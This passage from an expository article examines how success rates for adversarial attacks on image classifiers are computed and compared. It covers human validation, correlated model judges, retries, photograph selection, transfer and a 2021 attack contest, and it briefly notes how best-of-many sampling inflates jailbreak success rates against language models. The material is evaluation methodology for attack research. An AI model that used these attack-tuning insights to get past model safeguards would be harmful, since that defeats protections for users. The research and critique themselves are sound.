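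ACA shows how confusing the first case can be. Fazlija and colleagues ran its images through four other classifiers, none of which the attack had targeted. All four misclassified 53% of the images, so a panel of these classifiers would unanimously reject the original label for more than half of them. The attack may transfer extremely well, but it may also be that many of these rather abstract images no longer show the original object, and nobody has asked people to check whether they do.

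The same problem exists for language models that mark other models' answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves because they accept wrong answers they would have given too. The effect was strongest for models from the same company or family.

Adding more judges helps less than one would hope. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine language models carries as much information as 2.0 to 2.4 independent judges. For $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the usual formula is

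$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

The published range corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.34 to 0.44. At that level, even an unlimited number of judges would provide less information than three independent ones. Using a different kind of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models on text and found that their errors were also correlated.

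### Testing a model before using it

Researchers can test statistically whether a model may replace a human annotator. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares the model with each annotator in turn, and allows it to be slightly worse because it is cheaper. The replacement is justified if the model wins at least half of the comparisons.

That test assumes the same people annotate every item, whereas Fazlija and colleagues gave each participant a different random selection. *AltRA-Test* (2026) does not make this assumption. It repeatedly draws a few human ratings for each item, replaces one with the model's rating, and checks whether the raters still agree as well as before. About 100 items are often enough. AdvPP's images have enough ratings for this test, but most of Natural Color Fool's don't. Researchers would also need new human ratings for a sample of a new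 attack's images before relying on the model for the rest, because the attack may fool a model in a new way.

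## How a success rate is computed

After people judge an attack's images, researchers convert the judgments into a percentage. The result depends on which images they count and what they divide by, so the same attack can score 81% or 28%, with both figures calculated correctly.

### Five rates for one attack

Suppose researchers run an attack on $N = 1{,}000$ images. Before the attack, the model classifies $C = 950$ of them correctly. The attack flips $F = 760$ of the 950 to a wrong label. The other 50 images were already wrong and stay wrong, so the model now misclassifies $W = 810$ images. People look at the 760 flipped images, confirm the original label for $V = 532$, and fail to notice the alteration in $U = 266$ of those 532.

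| Rate | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate: all misclassified images over all images | $W/N$ | 810/1,000 = 81% |
| Flip rate: newly misclassified images over those first classified correctly | $F/C$ | 760/950 = 80% |
| Approval rate: images with a confirmed label over those that fooled the model | $V/F$ | 532/760 = 70% |
| Validated success rate with a label check | $V/C$ | 532/950 = 56% |
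| Validated success rate with label and detection checks | $U/C$ | 266/950 = 28% |

Papers rarely use these names, and many simply call their figure the success rate, whichever one it is.

The validated success rate with a label check is the flip rate times the approval rate (80% × 70% = 56%). The two rates can be multiplied because people judged only images that had already fooled the model. Half of the images that passed the label check also went unnoticed, so the rate is 28% when both are required.

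### Errors the model would have made anyway

The error rate gives the attack credit for images that the model got wrong from the start. If those images stay wrong, a model with accuracy $a$ and a flip rate of $f$ has an error rate of

$$(1-a) + af$$

In the example, this adds only one point to the flip rate, but the difference is larger for weak attacks and inaccurate models. *Natural Color Fool* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows this by including a row for unaltered images, which count as successes against its nine models 5.8% to 19.2% of the time. The 19.2% is for Inception-v3. Using images made to fool a different model, Natural Color Fool scored 48.3% against Inception-v3, and an older colour attack, ACE, scored 27.6%. Excluding the images that Inception-v3 already misclassified leaves flip rates of at least 36% and 10%. Natural Color Fool's rate therefore goes from less than twice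 ACE's to about three and a half times as high.

*SoK* (2024), a survey of research on adversarial examples, warns that the usual success rate is inflated when the model already performs poorly. It proposes a score that compares the attack with unaltered inputs and is negative if the attack does worse than leaving the inputs unchanged.

Other papers avoid the problem by reporting the flip rate. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) and *SoundBreak* (2026), on attacks through sound, both define the attack success rate this way to exclude the model's ordinary mistakes. *SAIPAS* (2025), on radar images, calls the same quantity the fooling rate, but calculates it for each class and then averages over classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

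Chen and colleagues divide by all images in their contest, but they chose only images that the target models classified correctly, so the error rate and the flip rate are the same. Fazlija and colleagues also chose only correctly classified images, and they point out that an attacker could otherwise leave a misclassified image unchanged and claim a success.

An image synthesised from a written description has no original for the model to classify. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* therefore generates an ordinary image from the same description, and counts the attack only if the model recognises the ordinary image. If the model recognises half of such images, seven tries will produce at least one it recognises 99% of the time. These tries don't inflate the attack's success rate, because they only establish that the model can normally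 recognise what is described.

### What an approval rate leaves out

The rates of 86.6% and 88.8% that Song and colleagues report for their synthesised digits are approval rates. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) report the same kind of figure in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*. They retrained an image generator to produce digits that fool a model with a certified defence, kept only the digits that did, and asked people to label them. On average, people gave 80% of these digits the intended label, which Dunn and colleagues treat as the attack's success rate.

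They also tried the generator without the adversarial retraining. It fooled the model far less often, but people gave the intended label to 66% of the images that did fool it, compared with 80% for the attack. This approval rate doesn't measure how often each generator fools the model, which is the main difference between them.

### Rates that include both conditions

Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, report a validated success rate, which they call the "real" attack success rate. Five annotators rated how similar each altered text was in meaning to its original, on a scale from 1 to 4, and texts that averaged at least 2.5 counted as having the same meaning. The "real" rate is the ordinary success rate multiplied by the share of texts that met this threshold.

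Using validated success rates reversed the ranking of two versions of TextFooler. On film reviews, TextFooler fooled a classifier 96.4% of the time with a standard check on sentence similarity, and 89.0% of the time with Herel and colleagues' check, which is better at separating opposites such as "good" and "bad". The validated rates were 41.5% with the standard check and 61.4% with the new one. On Yelp reviews, validation lowered the standard version's rate from 90.5% to 7.2%.

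Readers have to work out the base of Herel and colleagues' success rates for themselves. The paper states that the rates come from 1,000 texts, but one variant with a 5.7% success rate on hateful tweets had 51 successes available for annotation. That implies a base of about 895, so they probably left out the tweets that the model misclassified before the attack.

Chen and colleagues' final contest score also requires an image to both fool the model and keep its meaning. Each of the 5,000 images that does so earns up to one point, depending on its visual quality, and the rest earn nothing. The winning team scored 2,210, or 44% of the maximum. The average quality that the team reports implies that it fooled the model on about 78% of the images. The share of images that both fooled the model and kept their meaning must be between 44% and 78%, but it can't be recovered exactly because the score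 also depends on visual quality.

Many papers report the model's errors and the human verdicts separately. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* divides misclassified texts by all altered texts, and gives the share that kept their sentiment in a separate table. *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, the AdvPP paper, also gives separate rates for models and people. If a share $a$ of the images fools the model and a share $b$ fools people, the share that fools both lies between

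$$\max(0,\ a+b-1) \quad \text{and} \quad \min(a,b)$$

At its strongest setting, AdvPP fooled the model 91.3% of the time and people 25.4% of the time, so between 16.7% and 25.4% of its images fooled both. At its mildest setting, the rates were 84.5% and 31.2%, so between 15.7% and 31.2% fooled both. Because these ranges overlap, the published figures don't show which setting produces more images that fool both.

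The choice of human check can change the success count more than any of these factors. In *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019), workers confirmed the labels of 98.7% of one set of synthesised images, but only 70.8% of such images passed as real. Non-adversarial images from the same generator passed 74.7% of the time, so most of the shortfall comes from the generator rather than the attack.

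Calculating the 28% in the worked example also requires people to judge each image on its own. In AdvPP's paired test, even a perfect attack would fool people only 50% of the time. Dunn and colleagues asked workers to pick the one generated image out of ten. A perfect image would go undetected 90% of the time in that test, and theirs went undetected about half the time. Multiplying a flip rate by one of these scores would give a number whose maximum depends on how many images the researchers showed at once.

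*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) calculates a rate much like the 28%, but with an automatic detector instead of people. It multiplies the success rate by the share of attacks that the detector misses. None of the human studies described here reports the equivalent rate for people.

### Retries

An attacker who can try again has a better chance. If each attempt on an image succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

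$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A 30% chance per attempt becomes 83% if the best of five attempts counts.

If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success on every image, at least one of five attempts will succeed on about 83% of images. This is the highest best-of-five rate that independent attempts can reach when the average chance is 30%. At the other extreme, an attack that always works on 30% of images and never on the rest has a 30% success rate whether it gets one attempt per image or five. Most attacks probably fall between these extremes, so researchers have to measure the best-of-five rate directly.

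Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found both effects in the related field of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a language model to comply with a harmful request. In one published comparison, a new method scored 89% and an older one 31%, but the new method's result was chosen from 392 responses per request, while the older method got only one. Even a 1% chance of success per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 attempts. In their own experiment, the average success rate per attempt stayed near 20% under most settings. The best-of-49 rate still rose as they made the model's responses more random, because many requests that had almost never worked now had a small chance of working on each attempt.

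The effect of retries also depends on whether the attacker checks the label before stopping. Suppose each attempt fools the model 30% of the time, and people would confirm the label for 70% of the images that fool it. A single attempt then produces a valid success 21% of the time. An attacker who makes up to five attempts and stops at the first image that fools the model gets a valid success 58% of the time. If the attacker also checks that image and uses any remaining attempts when the label has changed, the rate rises to 69%.

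Some retries are part of the attack itself. For each photograph, Natural Color Fool draws 50 random colour schemes, refines the most effective one, repeats this ten times, and uses a substitute model to choose the best result. The success rate against the substitute therefore benefits directly from 500 draws, while any other model is tested on only one image per photograph.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) argues that restarts and extra tuning give some attacks an unfair advantage. It proposes counting every use of the model and giving all attacks the same limit. *Back in Black* (2021) makes a similar point about two attacks on the same type of network, with published success rates of 92.2% and 100%. Those figures alone don't show which attack is better, because papers differ in what counts as a success, including whether the attack must stay within a fixed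 number of queries.

The right number of attempts depends on the attacker. A spammer can try thousands of versions of a message, but a banned visitor in disguise may get only one chance to walk past the guards.

### Targets, missing failures and hand-picked images

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular wrong label chosen in advance. Every targeted success also counts as an untargeted one, so the targeted flip rate on the same images can't be higher, and it is often much lower. On ImageNet, Dunn and colleagues could make a generator fool a classifier more than 99% of the time within 40 training steps. They typically needed about 100 steps to get a chosen label for more than 10% of images.

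The approval rate doesn't show the difference between targeted and untargeted attacks. In Dunn and colleagues' digit experiments, it was 80% for both. AdvPP's tests were targeted on digits and untargeted on ImageNet, where trying all 1,000 classes would have been impractical, so its success rates on the two datasets measure different things. Song and colleagues warn readers about this difference when they compare their targeted attacks with published untargeted ones.

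A success rate can also leave out failures. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, defines an adversarial example as an input that the attacker intends to be misclassified, whether or not the attack succeeds. He notes that if the term covered only successful inputs, the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition. Song and colleagues effectively count only successes when they restart their search until an image fools the model, as does AdvPP when its filter removes its failures on digits.

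Dunn and colleagues generated images for each pair of intended and target labels until 200 had fooled the model or 100 seconds had passed. They found no image of a 0 that the model classified as a 1, and left that pair out. Counting it as zero would lower an average of 80% over 90 pairs by less than a percentage point. The number of images they discarded matters more, because a validated success rate would have to include those images in its denominator.

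Choosing which images people see can distort the result just as much. Suppose the researchers in the worked example show people the 100 best-looking of their 760 flipped images, and people confirm 95 of the labels. Multiplying 95% by the flip rate would give a success rate of 76%, when the true rate is 56%. This check establishes only that at least 95 of the 950 attempts, or 10%, produced a valid image. Showing people a random sample of the flipped images avoids this selection bias.

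Chen and colleagues scored how closely each submitted image resembled its original, mainly to stop contestants from selecting suitable pictures online and submitting them. Such pictures could have had a high success rate without any attack.

### How precise the human figure is

Researchers often ask people about only some of the successes. If people approve a share $\hat p$ of $n$ randomly chosen images, an approximate 95% interval for the approval rate is

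$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

With 70 of 100 approved, the interval runs from about 61% to 79%. Multiplying by a flip rate of 80% gives a validated success rate between 49% and 63%. The flip rate is also uncertain, but with 950 images this widens the range by only a fraction of a percentage point. Running the attack on thousands more images would therefore barely narrow the range unless people also judged more of them.

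Most of Herel and colleagues' validated rates come from samples of 100 pairs. On film reviews, the formula gives roughly 32% to 51% for the standard version of TextFooler and 53% to 69% for the version with the new similarity check. The reversal in the ranking is probably real, but the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

These intervals treat every judgement as independent, which judgements by the same person are not. The formula for panels of model judges carries over with a small change. If each person judges $m$ images and any two of that person's judgements have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ judgements carry about as much information as

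$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Suppose the 100 judgements come from five people who each judged 20 images. Even a correlation of 0.05 reduces them to the equivalent of 51, and the interval widens to between 57% and 83%.

Several votes on the same image are not independent either. If five people judge each of 20 images and always agree, their 100 votes provide only as much information as 20 independent votes, and the interval runs from 50% to 90%. Fazlija and colleagues' mixed-effects model accounts for both shared raters and shared images.

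A study can collect many judgements from very few people. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), three members of the research group each labelled all 2,629 images with which a standard attack had fooled their classifier, along with the clean version of each, for a total of 15,774 judgements. Because they labelled every successful image, the approval rate has no error from sampling the attack's images. However, the three know the dataset well and may label tiny pictures differently from other people.

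### Correcting for judges' mistakes

A larger sample doesn't help if the judges make systematic mistakes. Let sensitivity be the share of valid images that judges accept, and specificity the share of invalid images that they reject. Sensitivity here is a simple percentage of correct answers on valid images, not $d'$. If the true approval rate is $v$, judges will on average report

$$m = \text{sensitivity} \times v + (1-\text{specificity})(1-v)$$

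Chouldechova and colleagues use this equation, in different notation, for the judges in jailbreak studies. Solving it for $v$ gives the correction

$$v = \frac{m + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose judges approve 70% of the images. If they are lenient, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70%, the true rate is 62%. If they are strict, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, it is 87%. With a flip rate of 80%, the validated success rate would be 49% in the lenient case and 69% in the strict one.

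A comparison of two attacks can be unfair even when the same judges evaluate both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems, where half of the attempts truly succeed against each and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. The same could happen with images. Judges might reject valid pictures from an attack that produces blurry images, but accept invalid ones from a generator that draws convincing pictures of a similar species.

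Sensitivity is easier to estimate than specificity. Researchers can estimate it by mixing in untouched images with known labels, as Song and colleagues did, although valid adversarial images are probably harder to label than clean ones. To estimate specificity, they would need images that look like the attack's output and that experts agree show the wrong class, but few studies include any.

The correction also makes the estimate less precise. With the lenient judges, the interval widens from 61%–79% to 48%–75%, even if their sensitivity and specificity are known exactly. As judges get closer to guessing, the denominator approaches zero and the result becomes meaningless.

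None of this applies directly to detection. A person's failure to notice an alteration is the outcome the researchers want to measure, so there is no more accurate answer to replace it with. Lucky guesses and a tendency to answer "real" still affect the rate, but researchers need a comparison with untouched images to account for them.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a success rate is an estimate of an underlying quantity, and that comparing two rates is meaningful if the underlying quantities are worth comparing and each rate is a valid measurement of its own quantity. They liken a violation of the first condition to a medical trial that compares two-year survival with a new treatment to three-year survival with the old one. More patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would still be useless.

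An 80% flip rate for one attack and a 70% approval rate for another fail the first condition in the same way, as do a best-of-five rate and a single-attempt rate. Two validated success rates can meet the first condition but fail the second, for example if one study used hand-picked images or much more lenient judges.

Success is harder to define for attacks that make language models produce harmful text than for attacks that cause a wrong label. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares eight ways of judging the same model outputs and finds that the judge and the cut-off change the success rate and, in one case, which of two models looks safer. It also reviews 76 papers and finds that many took their criterion from an earlier dataset or judging tool without stating it. Unrestricted adversarial examples raise a similar problem because they also need a judge, and because "valid" can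 mean a correct label, preserved meaning or an unnoticed change.

Researchers who publish the counts behind a rate make many of these problems easier to fix. Readers can calculate whichever rate another paper reports if they know how many images the classifier first labelled correctly, how many the attack flipped, how many were shown to judges, how many the judges confirmed, and how many the judges didn't notice had been altered. They would also need the number of attempts per image and how the researchers chose the images for people to judge. Without separate records of each attempt, readers can't convert a best-of-five rate into a single-attempt rate.

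## What happens when attacks are compared under the same conditions

A norm bound limits how much each attacker can change an image. If two attackers may both change every pixel by up to 8, the one who fools the model more often has the more effective attack within that limit. Without a bound, an attacker can usually succeed more often by altering the image more, so a success rate means little unless readers also know how visible the changes were.

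Bhattad and colleagues report that giving the borrowed texture more weight in their attack, tAdv, fools the model more often but makes the change easier to notice. On the image classifier ResNet-50, doubling the weight raised the success rate from 98.0% to 99.3%.

Each setting of an attack therefore gives one number for success and one for visibility, and these pairs form a curve. Most papers report one or two points on the curve, which can mislead, as the invented figures below show.

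| Attack and setting | Fools the model | Share of those that people don't notice | Fools both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, mild | 40% | 80% | 32% |
| A, strong | 90% | 30% | 27% |
| B, mild | 55% | 65% | 36% |
| B, strong | 75% | 50% | 38% |

Attack B fools both the model and people more often than attack A when both are tested under the same settings, whichever settings are chosen. A still looks far better if one paper reports a 90% success rate for A and another reports 55% for B.

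An attack's whole curve shifts when the victim model, the photographs or the attacker's knowledge of the victim changes, whereas changing the attack's settings only moves it to another point on the same curve.

### Six attacks against one hardened model

Fazlija and colleagues removed many of these differences by running six attacks on the same 2,966 photographs and the same model, a ResNet-50 trained to resist changes of up to 4 per pixel. Any wrong label counted as a success. The table compares four of the results with earlier rates. "Ordinary" means the model was not trained on adversarial examples.

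| Attack | Earlier rate | Conditions of the earlier test | Rate against the hardened model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Color Fool | 92.9% | Ordinary ResNet-18; Yuan and colleagues' own attack | 92.2% |
| cAdv | 99.8% | Ordinary ResNet-50, label chosen in advance; Bhattad and colleagues' own attack | 30.8% |
| cAdv | 100% | Ordinary ResNet-18; rerun by Yuan and colleagues | 30.8% |
| Hue-shift attack | 93.4% | Ordinary ResNet-18; rerun by Yuan and colleagues | 14.2% |
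| AdvPP | 91.3% | The victim in its own paper, strongest setting | 8.1% |

The other two attacks, DiffAttack and ACA, succeeded 45.2% and 42.8% of the time.

In the comparison by Yuan and colleagues, all three colour attacks fooled ResNet-18 more than 90% of the time, and Natural Color Fool had the lowest rate of the three. Against the hardened model, it was three times as successful as cAdv and more than six times as successful as the hue-shift attack. This large difference did not show on ResNet-18 because success rates close to 100% can't differ by much.

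Differences in settings can't explain much of this. Fazlija and colleagues used the same settings for Natural Color Fool as Yuan and colleagues, including the number of random colour schemes. For cAdv, they used the 50 colour hints that Bhattad and colleagues recommend. Fazlija and colleagues also made it easier for cAdv to succeed by accepting any wrong label, but its success rate still fell by more than two thirds.

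The choice of which photographs to count also explains little of the difference. Yuan and colleagues include photographs that the model misclassified before the attack, which made up 16.1% of the total for ResNet-18. Without them, the flip rate is still at least 91% for Natural Color Fool and at least 92% for the hue-shift attack. The remaining possible explanations are the victim model and the photographs, which changed together.

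Using the original settings is fair in one sense, but researchers chose those settings for ordinary models. AdvPP's 8.1% success rate is for one setting. Stronger guidance towards a wrong label would probably raise the rate and make the pictures look worse.

### Success and visibility in the same study

Each point on an attack's curve combines a success rate with the gap between people's ratings of real and altered images. GA-DMI-FSA was the only attack without access to the victim model.

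| Attack | Success rate | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | 2.39 |
| ACA | 42.8% | 1.87 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | 2.59 |
| Hue-shift attack | 14.2% | 1.98 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | 1.11 |
| GA-DMI-FSA | 3.6% | 1.01 |

In the results from Fazlija and colleagues, the more successful attacks generally looked more altered, although they write that success against the model does not correlate with how unnoticeable the changes are. The rank correlation between success rate and rating gap is 0.71 for the six main attacks and 0.82 for all seven. Chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about one time in seven with six attacks and one time in thirty with seven. This evidence is modest, but it fits the idea that attackers achieve higher success rates by making more visible changes.

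A few pairs of attacks can be ranked without knowing their full curves. DiffAttack fooled the model more often than cAdv, and its images looked more convincing to people. ACA did better than cAdv and the hue-shift attack on both measures, though its ratings were only slightly higher than the hue-shift attack's. ACA's advantage is also less certain because nobody checked what its images show.

Natural Color Fool and AdvPP can't be ranked this way, because Natural Color Fool almost always fools the model but makes changes that people spot easily, while AdvPP rarely fools it but looks much more natural. To find out which is better, someone would have to strengthen AdvPP or weaken Natural Color Fool until they succeeded equally often, as Song and colleagues did with their synthesised digits, and then ask people again. Testing all six attacks at three settings each would take 18 human studies,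 costing roughly £3,900 at about £215 per study. Computing time may be the larger obstacle, since ACA alone needs about 124 hours on a graphics processor to attack the full set of photographs once.

Yuan and colleagues tried to account for visibility with NIMA, a neural network that scores a picture's quality without comparing it to the original. On its technical scale, Natural Color Fool's images averaged 4.94, compared with 5.03 for the untouched photographs, 4.92 for the hue-shift attack and 4.72 for cAdv. They conclude that their attack doesn't damage image quality. In the human ratings, however, Natural Color Fool had the largest gap of all. Those ratings were for images made against a hardened model, so they don't prove the NIMA scores wrong, but they do show that a good score on images made against a model that is easier to fool doesn't guarantee natural images against a hardened one.

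### How the choice of photographs changes the rate

Fazlija and colleagues' photographs were unusually hard to attack, because an attack has to shift a model's output further to change a confident classification. For nearly every ImageNet class, they started with the five photographs that the hardened model classified correctly with the most confidence, and aimed to keep three after discarding any that looked edited.

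The hue-shift attack shows how hard it is to separate the effect of the choice of photographs from that of the victim model. Yuan and colleagues made hue-shifted images against one model, Inception-v3, and tried them on five other, adversarially trained models. After allowing for the photographs those models already got wrong, the images flipped at least 37% of the correct answers on three of the models, but at most 22% on the other two. Fazlija and colleagues could try up to 1,000 colour shifts directly on their victim, which should be easier than transferring images made for another model, and succeeded 14.2% of the time. Their choice of photographs may have lowered that rate, but hardened models differ so much in their resistance to colour changes that the victim alone could explain it.

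The best evidence on photographs comes from ordinary norm-bounded attacks. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) took the 19,025 ImageNet validation images that seven models all classified correctly. They called an image fragile if random noise or a change of contrast made at least one model misclassify it. About half were fragile.

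They then attacked all the images using one model at a time and tested the results on the others. Images made against ResNet-50 fooled another classifier, DenseNet-121, 28% of the time. The rate was 44% for the fragile half and 14% for the rest. The attack and both models were the same, so a researcher could triple the success rate by choosing different photographs.

For projected gradient descent, the less confident a model was in the correct answer, the more often the attack transferred, with a correlation of about 0.6. Smaller changes were also enough to overturn less confident answers. If the same holds for unrestricted attacks, Fazlija and colleagues' selection of photographs lowered the success rates and made the successful images look more altered than they would have with typical photographs.

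A better-known result from Ozbulak and colleagues is less alarming than it sounds. They drew 1,000 photographs at random, measured how often the attacks transferred, and repeated this 10,000 times. The highest and lowest rates differed by up to 12.5 percentage points. The researchers warn that even random selection can lead to conflicting results.

That is the difference between the two most extreme draws out of 10,000. For a success rate near 50%, a sample of 1,000 has a standard error of

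$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1000}} \approx 1.6 \text{ points}$$

and the extremes of 10,000 such samples should lie about 12 points apart by chance alone. Two researchers who each draw one random sample would normally get rates within about 4.5 points of each other. A gap of two or three points between papers therefore means very little, but random sampling can't explain a gap of 30. Deliberate selection can.

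### What the attacker knows and how long they may try

Which attack works best can depend on whether the attacker has full access to the victim model. Yuan and colleagues tested both cases on the same photographs. With full access to ResNet-18, cAdv fooled it every time and Natural Color Fool fooled it 92.9% of the time. When they tried the same altered images on another model, VGG-19, cAdv's success rate fell to 40.8% and Natural Color Fool's fell only to 72.1%. Both attacks still had an effect, since VGG-19 gets only 11.4% of the unaltered photographs wrong.

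Researchers sometimes compare attacks without saying that the attackers have different knowledge. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) looked for such cases in a survey of 164 black-box attacks, in which the attacker can't see inside the target model. They sorted the attacks by whether the attacker may query the model, how detailed its outputs are, and how much similar training data the attacker has.

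In one published comparison, a new attack needed an average of 1,242 queries per image and an older one, Square Attack, needed 2,317. But Square Attack was at a disadvantage because its attacker had less information. The new attack also used four other models as guides, and Square Attack used none. When Suya and colleagues first tried images made against the same four models and ran Square Attack only on the failures, the average dropped to 117 queries.

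They also object to giving every attack the same number of steps, since some attacks take much longer per step. One attack they tested was slightly less successful than another after 100 steps, but it ran almost twice as fast and was more successful when both had 30 minutes per batch. They recommend running attacks until the success rate stops rising, and limiting them by time if a limit is needed.

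These examples are mostly norm-bounded attacks, but the same concern applies to Fazlija and colleagues' comparison. For each photograph, the hue-shift attack may try 1,000 random shifts and Natural Color Fool samples 500 colour schemes, while AdvPP produced a single picture. Ten independent attempts per photograph could raise AdvPP's success rate from 8.1% to as much as 57%, so the reported rate is partly due to AdvPP having only one attempt.

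Extra attempts help unrestricted attacks even more than bounded ones, because an attacker with several pictures that fool the model can submit the most natural-looking one.

### Whether the images also fool other models

Fazlija and colleagues took the images that had fooled their hardened model and tested them on four ordinary classifiers. The table gives the results for the ordinary ResNet-50, which classified 98.9% of the untouched photographs correctly. The last column, calculated from the published rates, shows how many of all 2,966 photographs each attack turned into an image that fooled both the hardened and the ordinary ResNet-50.

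| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy on the successful images | Fooled both versions, share of all photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Color Fool | 65.6% | 32% |
| ACA | 26.6% | 31% |
| DiffAttack | 52.6% | 21% |
| cAdv | 74.5% | 8% |
| AdvPP | 85.5% | 1% |
| Hue-shift attack | 95.3% | 1% |

ACA looks far ahead in the first column of figures but level with Natural Color Fool in the second. The first column excludes every photograph on which the attack had already failed, which for ACA was more than half. Its successes transferred to the other three classifiers almost as well, reducing their accuracies to between 30% and 36%. This may be partly because ACA altered some images enough to change their correct labels.

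Natural Color Fool transferred less well in this comparison than in its original paper. Yuan and colleagues made their images against ResNet-18 and fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 with 66.7% of them. Fazlija and colleagues reported a rate of 34%, even though they counted only images that had already fooled one model. They also used different photographs and tuned the attack to a hardened model, which may rely on different features from an ordinary one.

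Fazlija and colleagues also checked whether images that fooled more of the four classifiers looked more or less real to people. Within each attack, the rank correlation was close to zero, from −0.16 for DiffAttack to 0.08 for cAdv. DiffAttack's correlation is too large to be due to chance, so its images that fooled the most classifiers looked slightly less real. They conclude that fooling other models and fooling people are largely separate goals.

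This is probably true in part, but the test was not very sensitive. About 92% of the hue-shifted images fooled none of the four classifiers, so there was almost no variation in transfer to correlate with visibility. Natural Color Fool's ratings were also too sparse to show much of a link. The true link could be moderately stronger than the published figures suggest.

### A contest with a fixed price for visible changes

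The 2021 contest run by Chen and colleagues dealt with the trade-off by deciding in advance how much a visible change should lower a submission's score. About a hundred teams made 3,007 submissions. The organisers picked 15,000 ImageNet photographs, 15 from each class, and split them into three sets of 5,000, one for each stage.

A computer did the scoring in the first two stages. Let $A$ be the success rate, $F$ the Fréchet distance between the original and altered sets, and $L$ the LPIPS distance between each altered image and its source, with values below 0.2 raised to 0.2 and values above 0.7 lowered to 0.7. The score was

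$$100 \times A \times \sqrt{1-\frac{\min(F,200)}{200}} \times \sqrt{1-2(L-0.2)}$$

The score explicitly trades success rate against LPIPS distance. Raising the success rate from 80% to 90% multiplies the score by 1.125. If the extra changes also raise the LPIPS distance from 0.2 to about 0.305, the last term falls to 0.89 and cancels the gain. Changes that keep the distance below 0.2 do not lower that term.

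The ten teams with the best machine scores in the second stage went through to the final, along with ten more that experts chose from the teams below them. In the final, human judgments replaced the two distance terms. Five people compared each successful image with its original and voted on whether it kept the same meaning. Five people also graded its quality on five levels, from practically the same as the original to barely recognisable. The vote and the grade together gave each image up to one point.

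| Team | First-stage success | First-stage score | Second-stage success | Second-stage score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRandom | 87.0% | 82.0 | 82.8% | 74.9 | 2,210 |
| GoodAdv | 46.1% | 42.4 | 76.0% | 57.3 | 2,114 |
| DemiguiseWoo | 92.8% | 84.7 | 76.6% | 63.3 | 1,861 |
| Advers | 95.1% | 87.8 | 80.0% | 66.3 | 1,816 |
| fangzheng00 | 78.3% | 71.2 | 80.0% | 56.4 | 1,805 |

Of these five teams, Advers had the highest success rate in the first stage but finished fourth, while GoodAdv had the lowest and finished second.

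Advers fell behind because of low image quality. It still fooled the target models on 95.5% of the images in the final, but its average quality (its final score divided by its successes) was only 1.9 out of 5, with images that changed meaning counted as zero. AdvRandom fooled the models on about 78% of the images and averaged 2.85, so it had about a fifth fewer successes but 50% higher average quality.

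The two teams' methods explain this well. Advers allowed changes of up to 32 per pixel on every image. AdvRandom tried caps of 4, 6, 8, 12, 16, 32 and 64 in turn. At each cap, it made the image against one group of eight models and checked it on a second group, stopping when the second group gave the correct class a probability below 1%. It therefore made large changes only to photographs for which smaller ones had failed.

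AdvRandom won a contest for unrestricted attacks with a method that used a norm bound, although the bound varied from image to image. Fazlija and colleagues therefore classify the method as a restricted attack. Advers and fangzheng00 also capped the change per pixel.

The organisers attribute GoodAdv's second place to the good visual quality of its images. GoodAdv put most of its changes into fine detail, which people's eyes are less sensitive to. But its success rate had also risen sharply since the first stage. AdvRandom's members write that their average quality of 2.85 beat "the runner-up" at 2.3. If they mean GoodAdv, its final score implies that it fooled the models on about 92% of the images. If they mean the next-best team on quality, GoodAdv's quality was at most 2.3, so its success rate must have been at least about 92%. Better images may explain why GoodAdv beat Advers, but no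 team's success rate can have been much higher than GoodAdv's.

The machine scores predicted human ratings poorly. In the second stage, the two distance terms cut Advers's score by 17% and fangzheng00's by 30%, so Advers's images did clearly better under the formula. In the final, people rated fangzheng00's images higher, with an average of 2.3 compared with 1.9 for Advers's. The teams may have adjusted their attacks in between, but a team that tuned its attack to the formula could easily have made choices that people disliked.

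A scoring rule like this makes it possible to declare a winner, but the organisers still decide how heavily to penalise visible changes. Someone who cares only about whether the object is recognisable, like the viewers of the pirated boxing match, would have preferred a smaller penalty and might have ranked Advers first. Publishing each team's success rate next to its human scores lets readers apply their own penalty.

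### Which comparisons are sound

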